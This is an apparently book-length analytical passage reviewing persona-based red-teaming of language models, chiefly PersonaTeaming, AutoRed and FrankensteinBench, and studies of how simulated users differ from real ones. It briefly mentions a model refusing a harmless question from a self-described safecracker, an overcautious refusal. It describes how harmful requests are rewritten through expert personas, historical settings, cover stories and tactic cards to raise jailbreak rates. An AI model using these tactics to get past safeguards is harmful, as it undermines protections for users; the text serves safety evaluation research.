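A tester who has no prompts from real novices or experts can ask a language model to write some. The most detailed tests come from the team behind PersonaTeaming, whose interactive version the 11 practitioners tried. In an automated experiment reported in *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as if they came from either "red-teaming experts" or "regular AI users". The prompts written with expert personas drew more unsafe responses, and still did on average when the team tested more models in 2026. But the personas differed in so many ways that skill may have had little to do with the result.

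### How PersonaTeaming works

PersonaTeaming extends RainbowPlus, a program that attacks a target model by rewriting seed queries over many rounds. RainbowPlus asks a language model for variants that fit a category of harm, such as encouraging discrimination, and an attack style, such as misspelling or a historical setting. Neither of these specifies who is asking, so PersonaTeaming adds a person:

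1. The program picks a seed query from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.
2. It picks a persona. An expert persona has a name, age, job, professional background and behavioural traits. A regular user's description has more about identity and circumstances, such as ethnicity, religion, political views and wealth.
3. A language model receives the persona and the query, and writes a new one-line prompt as that person.
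4. The target model responds, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the response is unsafe.

The tester can supply the persona or have the program generate one by asking a language model to invent a person who suits the seed query. A model then scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 on how suitable each is for producing harmful variants of that query. The score is based on the persona's background and behavioural traits, how well their skills match the query, and whether they would bring an unusual angle. The program keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie. Deng and colleagues say this tie-breaking rule stops the program from settling on one persona for a whole run.

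Suppose the seed query asks the maritime museum's chatbot for the answer to question 7, and the current persona is a retired ship's officer with a score of 0.6. The program then generates a new persona, a teacher preparing a school visit. The officer stays if the teacher scores 0.5, but if she also scores 0.6, she replaces the officer, and the next prompts may mention worksheets and pupils.

The score is only a language model's forecast, and the loop doesn't update it based on whether the persona's prompts succeed. Both types of persona are scored with the same question, so a regular-user persona is kept for seeming good at producing harmful prompts, and the personas that remain are a poor sample of ordinary people. Deng and colleagues also had to stress repeatedly to the model that they wanted everyday users, because it tended to invent experts anyway.

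Step 3 can also change what is being requested. The instruction is to write a new harmful prompt that suits the persona, and this prompt need not have the same aim as the seed query. In one of the team's examples, the seed query was a request for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. RainbowPlus on its own turned it into a question about misrepresenting sources on race, while the version written as a political strategist was a question about studies that a campaign could interpret selectively. Like the practitioners' reluctance to escalate when writing as themselves, this change can make one persona look more successful just because its requests were less harmful.

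### Measuring how varied the prompts are

A program could reach a high success rate by sending the same prompt over and over, so the experiments also measure variety. The main measure is

diversity score = 1 − Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU is the average overlap between the prompts in a set, and PersonaTeaming measures that overlap in single words. "Tell me the answer to question seven" and "What is the answer to question seven" share five of their seven words, so their overlap is about 0.71 and their diversity score, which is one minus the overlap, is about 0.29. Because the measure only compares words, two prompts that use the same trick in different words count as diverse.

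Two other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. One measure pairs each successful prompt with the most similar failed prompt and takes the difference between their embeddings, which should capture the change that made the attack work. It then averages the distances between these differences, so a high value means that different prompts succeeded because of different changes.

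The other embedding measure compares each successful prompt with its seed query. A high value means the successful prompts departed from their seed queries in many different directions. Deng and colleagues also say it measures how far prompts drift from the seed query, but it doesn't, because the value would be zero if every prompt moved a long way in the same direction.

### The 2025 experiment on GPT-4o

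In 2025, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, responded to them and judged the responses. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of 10 variants, or 2,000 prompts, with the same selection of up to 150 seed queries. Deng and colleagues wrote four fixed personas themselves. The experts were a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and the regular users were a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The table also includes the 2026 averages, which cover six target models:

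| Condition | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| RainbowPlus + political strategist | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| RainbowPlus + historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| RainbowPlus + stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| RainbowPlus + yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.133 | 0.633 |
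| RainbowPlus + generated experts | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| RainbowPlus + generated regular users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts alone | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.190 | 0.510 |
| Generated regular users alone | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.142 | 0.535 |

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a gain of up to 144.1 per cent, for the historical revisionist. The gain calculated from the rounded rates is (0.28 − 0.11) ÷ 0.11, or about 155 per cent. Rounding probably explains the whole difference. A rate printed as 0.28 could be anywhere from 0.275 to 0.285, and one printed as 0.11 anywhere from 0.105 to 0.115, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 139 to 171 per cent. For example, 227 successes in 2,000 for the baseline and 554 in 2,000 for the revisionist would round to the printed rates and give a gain of 144.1 per cent.

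The paper also reports an 89 per cent gain for the generated experts. Rounding can't explain this figure, because a rate that rounds to 0.23 implies a gain of at least 96 per cent.

The revisionist's lead over the baseline is far too large to be due to chance, but the gains for the fixed regular users are much less certain. A rise from 0.11 to 0.13 would be borderline significant even if all 2,000 prompts were independent, and they aren't fully independent because the ten variants in a round share a starting point. The yoga instructor succeeded at least once in 40 per cent of rounds, compared with 44 per cent for the baseline, although Deng and colleagues write that every persona added to RainbowPlus improved this figure.

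### Six target models

The 2026 experiment kept GPT-4o as writer and judge but added five targets: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The GPT-4o results are the same as in 2025. All six models are well behind current models, so the comparison between personas is more useful than the rates themselves.

The historical revisionist again had the highest average success rate. This persona added 12 to 17 percentage points on the GPT and Qwen models, but only 3 points on each Gemini model. The generated experts did no better than the baseline on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

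The two fixed regular-user personas averaged slightly below the baseline. Neither beat it on any of the three smaller models, but both did on GPT-4o, and the mother persona also did on the larger Qwen model. Deng and colleagues explain that such personas work on smaller models but less well on more robust ones, but these results, if anything, suggest the opposite.

Generated regular-user personas produced the most varied prompts, with a diversity score of 0.670, but barely improved on the baseline's success rate. For testers who want both variety and a high success rate, Deng and colleagues recommend adding generated expert personas to RainbowPlus. That advice is reasonable given these averages, whatever explains the expert personas' success.

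When generated regular users were used without RainbowPlus against the larger Qwen model, their diversity score fell to 0.10, but their success rate was 0.21, about twice the baseline's. Deng and colleagues say these prompts had converged on wording close to the seed queries. If so, fairly plain requests worked better on this model than elaborate ones. None of the nine conditions sent the seed queries unchanged, so we can't tell from these experiments how much any of the rewriting helped.

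### Whether skill explains the gap

The fixed personas differ in much more than skill. Of the two experts, the strategist understands elections, voter psychology and manipulation, and wants to shape policy. The revisionist is a historian of Southeast Asia who wants to challenge Western accounts of the past. Both have domain expertise and a motive, but neither description includes any knowledge of how language models refuse requests, so "red-teaming expert" is a misleading name for them. The yoga instructor, who is meant to represent a regular user, has a background in computer science.

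A simpler explanation for the revisionist's success is that his persona moves requests into earlier eras. Historical settings seem to have worked on GPT-4o whoever was asking, and he probably just used them more often. Deng and colleagues point out that a historical setting was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. In their lists of the words that best distinguish successful prompts from failed ones, "historical" and "prohibition" appear both for RainbowPlus alone and for the stay-at-home mother, whose list also includes "1920s" and "great depression".

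Two experts and two regular users are too few to support a general claim. Using thousands of prompts makes the estimate for each persona more precise but doesn't increase the number of personas. If the labels were unrelated to the results, the two experts would still rank in the top two of the four by chance one time in six.

The generated personas are better evidence, because the program created many of them. But its instructions specified experts who would be effective at producing *harmful* variants and regular users who would be effective at producing *interesting* ones. That difference could account for some or all of the gap between 0.223 and 0.160.

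Deng and colleagues suggest that, besides skill, stated motives and goals raise the success rate, while everyday details such as age, family and routine make the prompts more varied. The claim about motives is plausible, but the experts' motives came with matching skills, so the experiment can't separate the two. The evidence on everyday details is mixed, and the stay-at-home mother's prompts were less varied on average than the baseline's. Changing the persona from round to round may matter more, since both kinds of generated persona, when combined with RainbowPlus, produced more varied prompts than their fixed counterparts. Deng and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of which identities make the best attackers, and recommend reporting the personas that failed as well as those that succeeded.

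Using GPT-4o in several roles is another problem. In 2025 it may have written prompts that happened to exploit its own weaknesses, and as judge it may have missed the same harms it missed when responding. Using other targets in 2026 helped, but GPT-4o was still the only judge.

If the judge made more mistakes on political manipulation than on family life, its errors alone could have created a gap between personas, as judging errors did between the two systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. No human checked the judge's work in the 2025 experiment, a limitation that Deng and colleagues acknowledge.

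A different definition of harm could also have changed the rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examined 76 red-teaming studies and found several approaches to defining harm, including taking definitions from earlier work (23 studies), using existing models (18) and using ratings of harm (12).

### Other tools that write with personas

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses no seed queries. It gives a language model one of many persona descriptions, which other researchers had derived from web text, and asks for a question that would draw a harmful answer. A second model then predicts how many of six small target models would respond unsafely. This second model predicted that 373 of 100,000 questions written with personas would draw unsafe responses from at least five of the targets, about 14 times the 26 of 100,000 written without personas.

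Some of that effect may arise because AutoRed attaches the persona to the finished prompt, so the request appears to come from an engineer or a virus researcher. The persona then works as a cover story, much like the misleading context that AILuminate's knowledgeable users provide. The persona may also make the request less objectionable. In one published example, a dog owner asks for home remedies instead of antibiotics, a request many dog owners might make in good faith.

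Diao and colleagues also sorted the personas behind their 820 most successful prompts by skill. They classed 50.37 per cent as advanced, while beginners accounted for 57 prompts. Showing that skilled personas do better would require comparing these counts with the number of advanced and beginner personas the program started with. If half the original personas were advanced, they would supply half the successes without being any more effective.

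A more useful experiment separates personas from tactics. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) started with an automated search that writes variants of a request, scores the responses and builds on the best ones. They added six personas, each with its own search, and cards describing attack tactics. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts and GPT-OSS 120B as the target, the success rate on 50 harmful goals rose from 57.7 to 97.3 per cent.

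Most of the improvement came from the tactic cards, which added 34.7 percentage points on their own. Adding personas raised the gain to 39.6 points, but the extra 5 or so may be due to running six searches instead of one. The personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per goal, which extra searches could also do. The cards' larger contribution fits the suspicion that PersonaTeaming's revisionist succeeded because of a tactic. Some of the personas used with the cards were students and others were experts, but the main results compare methods and attacking models rather than levels of expertise.

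A persona can succeed without being an expert. *Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen et al., 2026) simulates clients in psychological counselling, based on collections of counselling conversations. The simulated client talks to the target model over several turns and can seek reassurance, claim some clinical authority, present a harmful wish as a rational choice or speak in metaphors. Against GPT-5.1, the simulated clients succeeded 71 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 44 per cent for the best of four other multi-turn methods. They also beat all four methods on each of the other seven target models.

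These clients are more skilled at attacking a model than novices, however, because the program considers several possible messages at each turn and picks the one most likely to cause a failure. A real person in distress wouldn't do this. The judge also counts excessive sympathy as a failure, and a distressed client naturally invites sympathy. The simulated clients elicited concretely harmful content, such as instructions for self-harm, at an average rate of 27 per cent, slightly below the 29 per cent of one rival method.

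The model playing the persona also has to comply when asked to write harmful prompts. In one of AutoRed's tests, Mistral 7B produced 4,512 high-scoring questions and Llama 3 8B produced none, probably because Llama had stronger safety training. Morasso and colleagues found that GPT-OSS refused to rephrase harmful goals, so they used Llama instead, while Xu and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. A model that softens its prompts more for a hostile persona than for a friendly one would distort any comparison between the two.

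Among these persona-based studies, only *The Invitation Trap* (2026) sets levels of skill in advance. It gives simulated users one of three levels of domain expertise, along with different degrees of agreeableness and openness. But an attacking agent tries to manipulate these users, so their expertise affects how they respond to an attack rather than how they write one. No published study appears to have varied the adversarial skill of a simulated prompt writer while keeping the rest of the persona the same.

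### A comparison that varies only skill

To isolate skill, researchers could write four versions of the same character. In the museum example, she might be a 52-year-old who wants her team to win the quiz. Her name, age and motive never change, but her job and her hobby do:

| | Low adversarial skill | High adversarial skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Low domain expertise** | Restores old furniture and studies how chess programs lose | Restores old furniture and studies how chatbots fail |
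| **High domain expertise** | Restores navigational instruments and studies how chess programs lose | Restores navigational instruments and studies how chatbots fail |

The furniture and the chess programs are there so that all four versions are about the same length and sound equally accomplished. Otherwise, the writer model might produce better prompts for one character just because that character seems cleverer.

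The researchers could adapt the scale in *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) if they need more than two levels of adversarial skill. It rates an attack's sophistication as low if the attack takes a single step or little expertise, medium if it takes several steps but no very specialised techniques, and high if it requires advanced tactics or detailed knowledge of the system. Because the scale combines skill with the number of steps, the experiment would have to give every version of a character the same number of messages and attempts.

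Every version would rewrite the same seed queries, and a reader who hasn't seen the persona would check that each rewrite kept the original request. The researchers would also send the seed queries unchanged to find out whether rewriting helps. Different models would write the prompts, respond to them and judge the responses. People would label a sample of responses from each version to check whether the judge makes more mistakes on some versions than on others. The researchers should report how often the writer model refused to rewrite a query.

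Suppose the four versions succeed at these invented rates: 10 per cent with neither skill, 14 per cent with domain expertise only, 22 per cent with adversarial skill only and 34 per cent with both. Adversarial skill adds 12 points for the furniture restorer, who lacks domain expertise, and 20 for the instrument restorer, who has it, an average of 16. Domain expertise adds 4 points without adversarial skill and 12 with it, an average of 8. The experiment would therefore show which skill matters more and whether each makes the other more useful, which a single comparison between "experts" and "regular users" can't do.

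Such a study would need about 775 independent prompts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 12 and 17 per cent. PersonaTeaming's 2,000 per condition would probably be enough, as long as they came from dozens of different characters. If all the prompts came from the quiz player, the result might depend on something peculiar to her.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used a similar design to study requests rather than personas. It took 147 harmful behaviours and separately neutralised the topic, the action requested and the level of detail. Neutralising the action changed how often AI agents accepted the request by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The paper cautions that these edits also changed the wording and sometimes made the request less natural, so the 19 points aren't purely the effect of the harmful action.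 Editing a persona has the same drawback, because changing its sentence about chatbots may alter the vocabulary of the resulting prompt as well as how cunning it is.

The comparison would also measure only how a language model responds to a *description* of skill. A model playing a novice still has all its knowledge. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) questions the assumption that such agents are plausible substitutes for real users.

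## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A simulated novice can stand in for a real one only if the two behave alike in the ways that affect the test. Researchers have checked this mostly for customers, pupils and everyday chatbot users, by comparing people and language models on the same tasks. The models tend to be easier to deal with than people and to display more knowledge than their roles call for. No one appears to have made the same comparison for simulated attackers, so applying these findings to red-teaming involves some guesswork.

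### Customers who are too helpful

The largest comparison used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, in which a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in that role on the same 165 tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

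About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and 15.3 per cent of people's were polite, compared with 49 per cent. The simulated customers also packed in more detail, such as a name, an email address and an order number all in one message. To score each feature, Zhou and colleagues calculate

similarity = 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulated value + human value) × 100

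which gives GPT-4o about 7 out of 100 for short messages and 48 for politeness. Their overall index combines many such scores with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rates match, and whether simulated customers rate the agent as people do. The best simulator scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The people were also playing customers, from written instructions. Someone whose own holiday is at stake might be ruder or more persistent, so simulated customers could differ from real ones by more than the measured gap.

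In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50 per cent by design. The agent's average with Americans was close to that, at 45.2 per cent, but the gap was much larger at some levels of difficulty. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60 per cent.

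Some of this pattern is probably chance. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "0 per cent" tasks were not impossible. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain by chance. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points per difficulty level for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single simulated "ordinary user" can therefore be a fair substitute for some people but not for others.

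### Models trained to write like users

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may be why they make such obliging customers. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the other side of the conversation instead. Their UserLM-8b learned from 343,951 real chats to predict the user's next message, given a general description of the user's goal and the conversation so far. It came much closer to people than GPT-4o did when told to play a user:

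| Measure (out of 100) | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap between messages and the description of the goal | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with mathematics and programming. The assistant's score fell from 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also played the user to 57.4 per cent with UserLM-8b, which they consider a more realistic estimate. But no people did these tasks, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. UserLM-8b also passed on less of the necessary information and often added demands of its own. The score could have fallen because real users explain things badly too, or because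 UserLM-8b simulates them poorly.

Later results for UserLM-8b conflict. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations and found UserLM-8b the closest to people on most measures. It had an advantage, because some of those conversations came from the collection it had trained on. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 62.0 on their index, below most of the general-purpose models. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b seems to imitate casual chatbot users well but not people with a detailed task, and a red-teamer's simulated user usually has a specific aim.

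### Knowledge that a novice shouldn't have

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) measured how much of a model's own ability shows through when it plays a beginner. It used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11. The half of the pupils kept for comparison with the models averaged 68.7 per cent. Six language models averaged between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent when told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes.

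The spread of the models' scores resembled the pupils' even less than random guessing did. That comparison is a little unfair, because all the simulated pupils had the same one-line description and so had little reason to differ. The models' high average scores are stronger evidence of a mismatch. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by limiting how many facts from a text the model could keep before answering, which worked better than asking it to act young. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, removing knowledge from the model itself.

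The problem can worsen during a conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children with set misconceptions, such as a faulty method of subtraction. They took moments when a child had shown too much knowledge to a teacher and recreated them in different ways. When GPT-5.3-chat saw only the teacher's last question, it again showed too much knowledge in 61.7 per cent of the subtraction cases. When it also saw the earlier conversation, it did so in 70.0 to 90.0 per cent. The choice of cases favours this result, because the same model had already failed in conversation in all of them. But four of the five model configurations did best with the single question, so a check on single prompts could easily miss the problem.

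Excess knowledge also affects what a simulated user accepts. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at conversations in which an assistant challenged something the user had said. Real users disputed the challenge 19 per cent of the time when the assistant was right and 24 per cent when it was wrong. For one GPT-based simulator, the figures were 21 and 49 per cent. A simulated novice like this might reject a wrong answer that would fool a real novice and keep asking until it got the right one, so a tester would overestimate how much help novices get. Testers could detect this by giving the same false answers to the simulator and to real novices and comparing how often each objects.

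They could also write down in advance what the simulated novice is allowed to know, a specification that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls an "epistemic boundary". A subject expert could then check the novice's messages for terms and corrections outside that boundary.

### Fluency, timing and stereotypes

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while ordinary language models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. Most of those models also made far fewer language errors. GPT-5.2, with only a generic description of a human user, made errors at about the human rate but wrote more than four times as many words. Checking for spelling mistakes alone would have made it look realistic. (UserLM-8b wrote only 90 words, partly because the researchers rejected any message from it longer than 25 words.)

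Simulated users also reveal their needs too soon. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a simulated programmer tended to make requests prematurely in the first half of a session. A real novice who wants a quiz answer from the maritime museum's chatbot might begin by asking how the quiz works, while a simulated one might ask for the answer, give a reason and specify the format in one message. Testers can detect this by listing the separate pieces of a request and counting how many appear in each message.

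Simulated users can give up too late or too early. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when playing the user, almost never ended a conversation at the right point. But when the assistant said it didn't know the answer and suggested another subject, GPT-4o stuck to its original question only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for UserLM-8b. A simulated attacker that gives up too late would make more attempts than a real novice, and one that gives up too early would too readily take a refusal as final. Success rates don't show either problem, so testers need to compare how many times real and simulated novices try again after a refusal.

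More detailed personas don't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues gave three models either the generic description or a persona that suited the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. With the tailored personas, all three models revealed personal information in patterns less like those of real users. A simulated user can also become a stereotype by mentioning its background in every message. Testers could count how often real and simulated users mention such details. They could also hide the personas and ask readers to guess them from the prompts. If readers identify simulated novices far more easily than real ones, the model is probably exaggerating.

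Security behaviour is closer to red-teaming. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* tests 12 models against 15 earlier studies of people, and the models' average scores range from 50 to 64 out of 100. In the tests of behaviour, a simulation in which the experiment has no effect scores 50. A high score on these tests is also poor evidence of realism, because the formula rewards exaggeration. A simulation scores above 95 only if it makes the behaviour at least 63 times as common in one condition as in the other, however small the difference was among people.

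### When style or self-description changes the answer

Even realistic simulated users can distort a test, because models respond to how a person writes as well as to what they ask. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite questions in the style of 1,200 personas, then checked that the rewritten text still contained the answer. They report average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points between the best and worst personas on three benchmarks.

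These gaps seem to be relative changes rather than percentage-point differences in accuracy. On the programming benchmark, one model's accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is six points, or a third of its original score. Choosing the best and worst groups after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap. Still, the pattern wasn't random, since fourteen personas were among the worst for most of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of those were described as "less than high school-educated". Truong and colleagues caution that the rewrites reflect a model's assumptions about such people, not how they write.

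In red-teaming, a "novice" prompt might draw a less useful answer than an "expert" one because of its style, even if the safeguards treat both the same way. A judge that counts only detailed answers as unsafe would then record fewer failures for the novice prompt. Sending the same request in several styles would show how much of the difference comes from style.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, left the factual question alone and put a description of the person asking in front of it. On biomedical questions, descriptions that had nothing to do with the subject cut the accuracy of one model, Claude Sonnet 3, from 40.2 to 18.1 per cent. Newer models were generally steadier. Sometimes the description caused a refusal: a model wouldn't tell a self-described safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli. (It is Greece's.)

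If a tester leaves "I am a beginner" or "I am a chemist" in the prompt, the test measures how the target model responds to that claim as well as to the request. This is fair if real users make such claims, but not if the description was only meant to guide the model that writes the prompt.

### Checking a simulator against people

A red team that wants to use simulated novices or experts could check them like this:

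1. Recruit people at known levels of skill, testing domain expertise and adversarial skill separately. Give them a goal rather than a ready-made request, because the novices in the 92-person experiment mostly sent something close to the wording they had received. Record every message and when each person gives up.
2. Divide the people into two random groups. Use one to improve the simulator and the other to test it. The difference between the groups also shows how much variation to expect among people. On Balog and Bakken's measure of how far apart two sets of scores are, two halves of the pupils differed by 0.006, while the models differed from the pupils by at least 0.634.
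3. Have the simulator pursue the same goals, against the same target model and with the same limits on time and attempts.
4. Compare the full range of results as well as the averages: message length, vocabulary, errors, number of turns, how soon the request emerges and how often the target refuses.
5. Show blind raters pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and ask which is real. Then ask them to judge the skill of each user, since a simulated novice could pass for a person while sounding like an expert.
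6. Decide before looking at the results how large a difference in refusal rates is acceptable.

Blind raters already have trouble telling some simulated users from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real and simulated users of programming assistants and picked the simulated user as the real one in 46 per cent of 312 judgements. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 40.5 to 51.6, so the raters may have been guessing or slightly able to tell the difference. Other simulators fail badly. When an AI judge in *SWE-WhatIf* tried to distinguish one of them from real users, its results were about 42 percentage points away from chance.

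Raters need to know what real novices sound like, but AILuminate's volunteers could only guess. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which 360 people saw a user's earlier messages, then chose between that user's real reply and a generated one. Similar style isn't enough, since the simulators in *MIMESIS* (2026) that best matched people's style weren't the hardest to tell from people.

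Even a simulator that passes can give the wrong refusal rate. Suppose 200 real novices and 200 simulated ones each send the museum's chatbot one message asking for a quiz answer. Some ask plainly, and others add a reason, such as having lost their worksheet. The chatbot refuses 90 per cent of plain requests and 40 per cent of those with a reason, whoever sends them. These numbers are invented:

| | Real novices | Refused | Simulated novices | Refused |
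|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 160 | 144 | 80 | 72 |
| Request with a reason | 40 | 16 | 120 | 48 |
| **Total** | **200** | **160 (80%)** | **200** | **120 (60%)** |

Simulated novices write messages of about the same length as real novices do, with similar spelling mistakes, but they give reasons three times as often. Blind raters pick the real message in 103 of 200 pairs, hardly better than chance, because people write messages both with and without reasons and the raters don't know how common each kind is. The simulated novices get past the refusal 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for real novices. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap runs from about 11 to 29 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

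In this case, the tester can correct the estimate by weighting the simulated results to match the real mix, which gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 per cent. This works only because the chatbot responds the same way to real and simulated messages of the same kind, and because the tester has enough real messages to know the mix.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

When a test is meant to find failures, it matters little whether simulated users behave like real ones. If a simulated novice gets the chatbot to reveal the quiz answer, the chatbot has a flaw that the museum can fix, whether or not a real visitor would have written that message. In the example above, the simulated novices were better than the real ones at exposing the chatbot's weakness to made-up reasons, because they gave such reasons more often. Expert personas like PersonaTeaming's can also help find failures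 without resembling any real expert.

The realism of simulated users still affects which failures a search finds. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was solely at fault in 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones. Human customers more often caused the problem, for instance by misunderstanding. A red team that relied on the simulated customers would see fewer of the failures that confused people cause. If it found no failures, that would be weak evidence that real users won't cause any.

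An estimate of how often real users encounter failures depends heavily on realism, because the simulation must reproduce the right mix of users, requests and persistence. *SimAI* (2026), which tests chatbots with 42 simulated vulnerable users, acknowledges that its safety estimates depend on how well the simulator represents vulnerable people.

Results for comparing systems fall somewhere in between. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that simulators with detailed user profiles rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. This is encouraging for judging which of two assistants is better. But a simulator could rank every system correctly and still make them all look twice as safe as they are.

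Prompting a simulator to be more realistic may not make its estimates more accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 0.18 to 0.29. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. In red-teaming, simulated users could search for weaknesses, and a smaller group of real novices and experts could then show how often each kind of user encounters them.

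## Rewriting plain queries into more sophisticated ones

Existing benchmarks contain thousands of plain requests, and a language model can rewrite each one as a more skilled person might write it, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a user. This takes little effort, but a rewrite can change several things at once that correspond to different skills.

Suppose a visitor to the maritime museum sends a badly spelt message asking the chatbot for the answer to question 7. A tester could change it in three ways:

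| What changes | In the museum | Skill it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The visitor corrects the spelling and makes clear that the name of one instrument is enough | Neither domain expertise nor adversarial skill |
| Framing | The visitor claims to be checking the printed answer sheet | Adversarial skill |
| Content | The visitor narrows the question to instruments that measure the sun's height from a shadow | Domain expertise |

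Only the change in content requires knowledge of navigation. A message can be very formal and still contain nothing that a ten-year-old wouldn't know. Persona-based rewriting, as in PersonaTeaming, can change all three at once, and sometimes the request too.

### When a query counts as complex

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, describe the "average Jane" as a malicious person with no expertise who might use published jailbreaks and have a language model improve her queries. They call a query complex only if *conceiving* the request takes specialised knowledge, regardless of "how formal, long, or well-written the query is". If a layperson could plausibly think of the idea, the query is simple, even if they could never carry it out.

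This criterion is useful because it keeps testers from mistaking long words for expertise, but Shukla and colleagues don't apply it consistently. It comes from their instructions to GPT-4.1, which is only half of their automatic classifier. The other half is the Dale–Chall formula, a 1948 readability measure based on sentence length and unfamiliar words. A query has to pass both tests to count as complex, so the classifier would label a short, readable question as simple even if only a specialist would think of asking it. The guidelines for human annotators also list jargon and length among the signs that a non-expert couldn't have written a query.

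The classifier matched human labels on 89.17 per cent of 120 queries. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same queries to choose among about 1.5 million combinations of settings. Labelling every query complex would have matched 76.7 per cent. The human labels are also uncertain, because the 14 computer science students who provided them had low agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Shukla and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the imbalance between simple and complex queries, and another measure of agreement gave 0.53.

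### Building FrankensteinBench

The resulting benchmark, FrankensteinBench, has 11,279 harmful queries in six areas, including finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Most come from seven existing benchmarks and have only automatic labels. The main results use a smaller test set, which the researchers assembled with more care:

1. They picked 528 queries from the existing benchmarks by hand, and judged 384 of them simple and 144 complex.
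2. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each of the 384 simple queries into a complex one, a step they call enhancement.
3. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini write another 256 complex queries from descriptions of risks.
4. They added 157 simple queries for balance.

This gave 1,325 queries, of which 784 were meant to be complex. The researchers then removed 86, mostly to test the classifier, which left 1,239. Only 47.3 per cent of these, or about 586, are labelled "complex" in the final labels. Even if all 86 removed queries were meant to be complex, 698 such queries would remain, so at least 112 must have been labelled "simple". Either some of the queries meant to be complex lacked specialised content, or the labels are unreliable.

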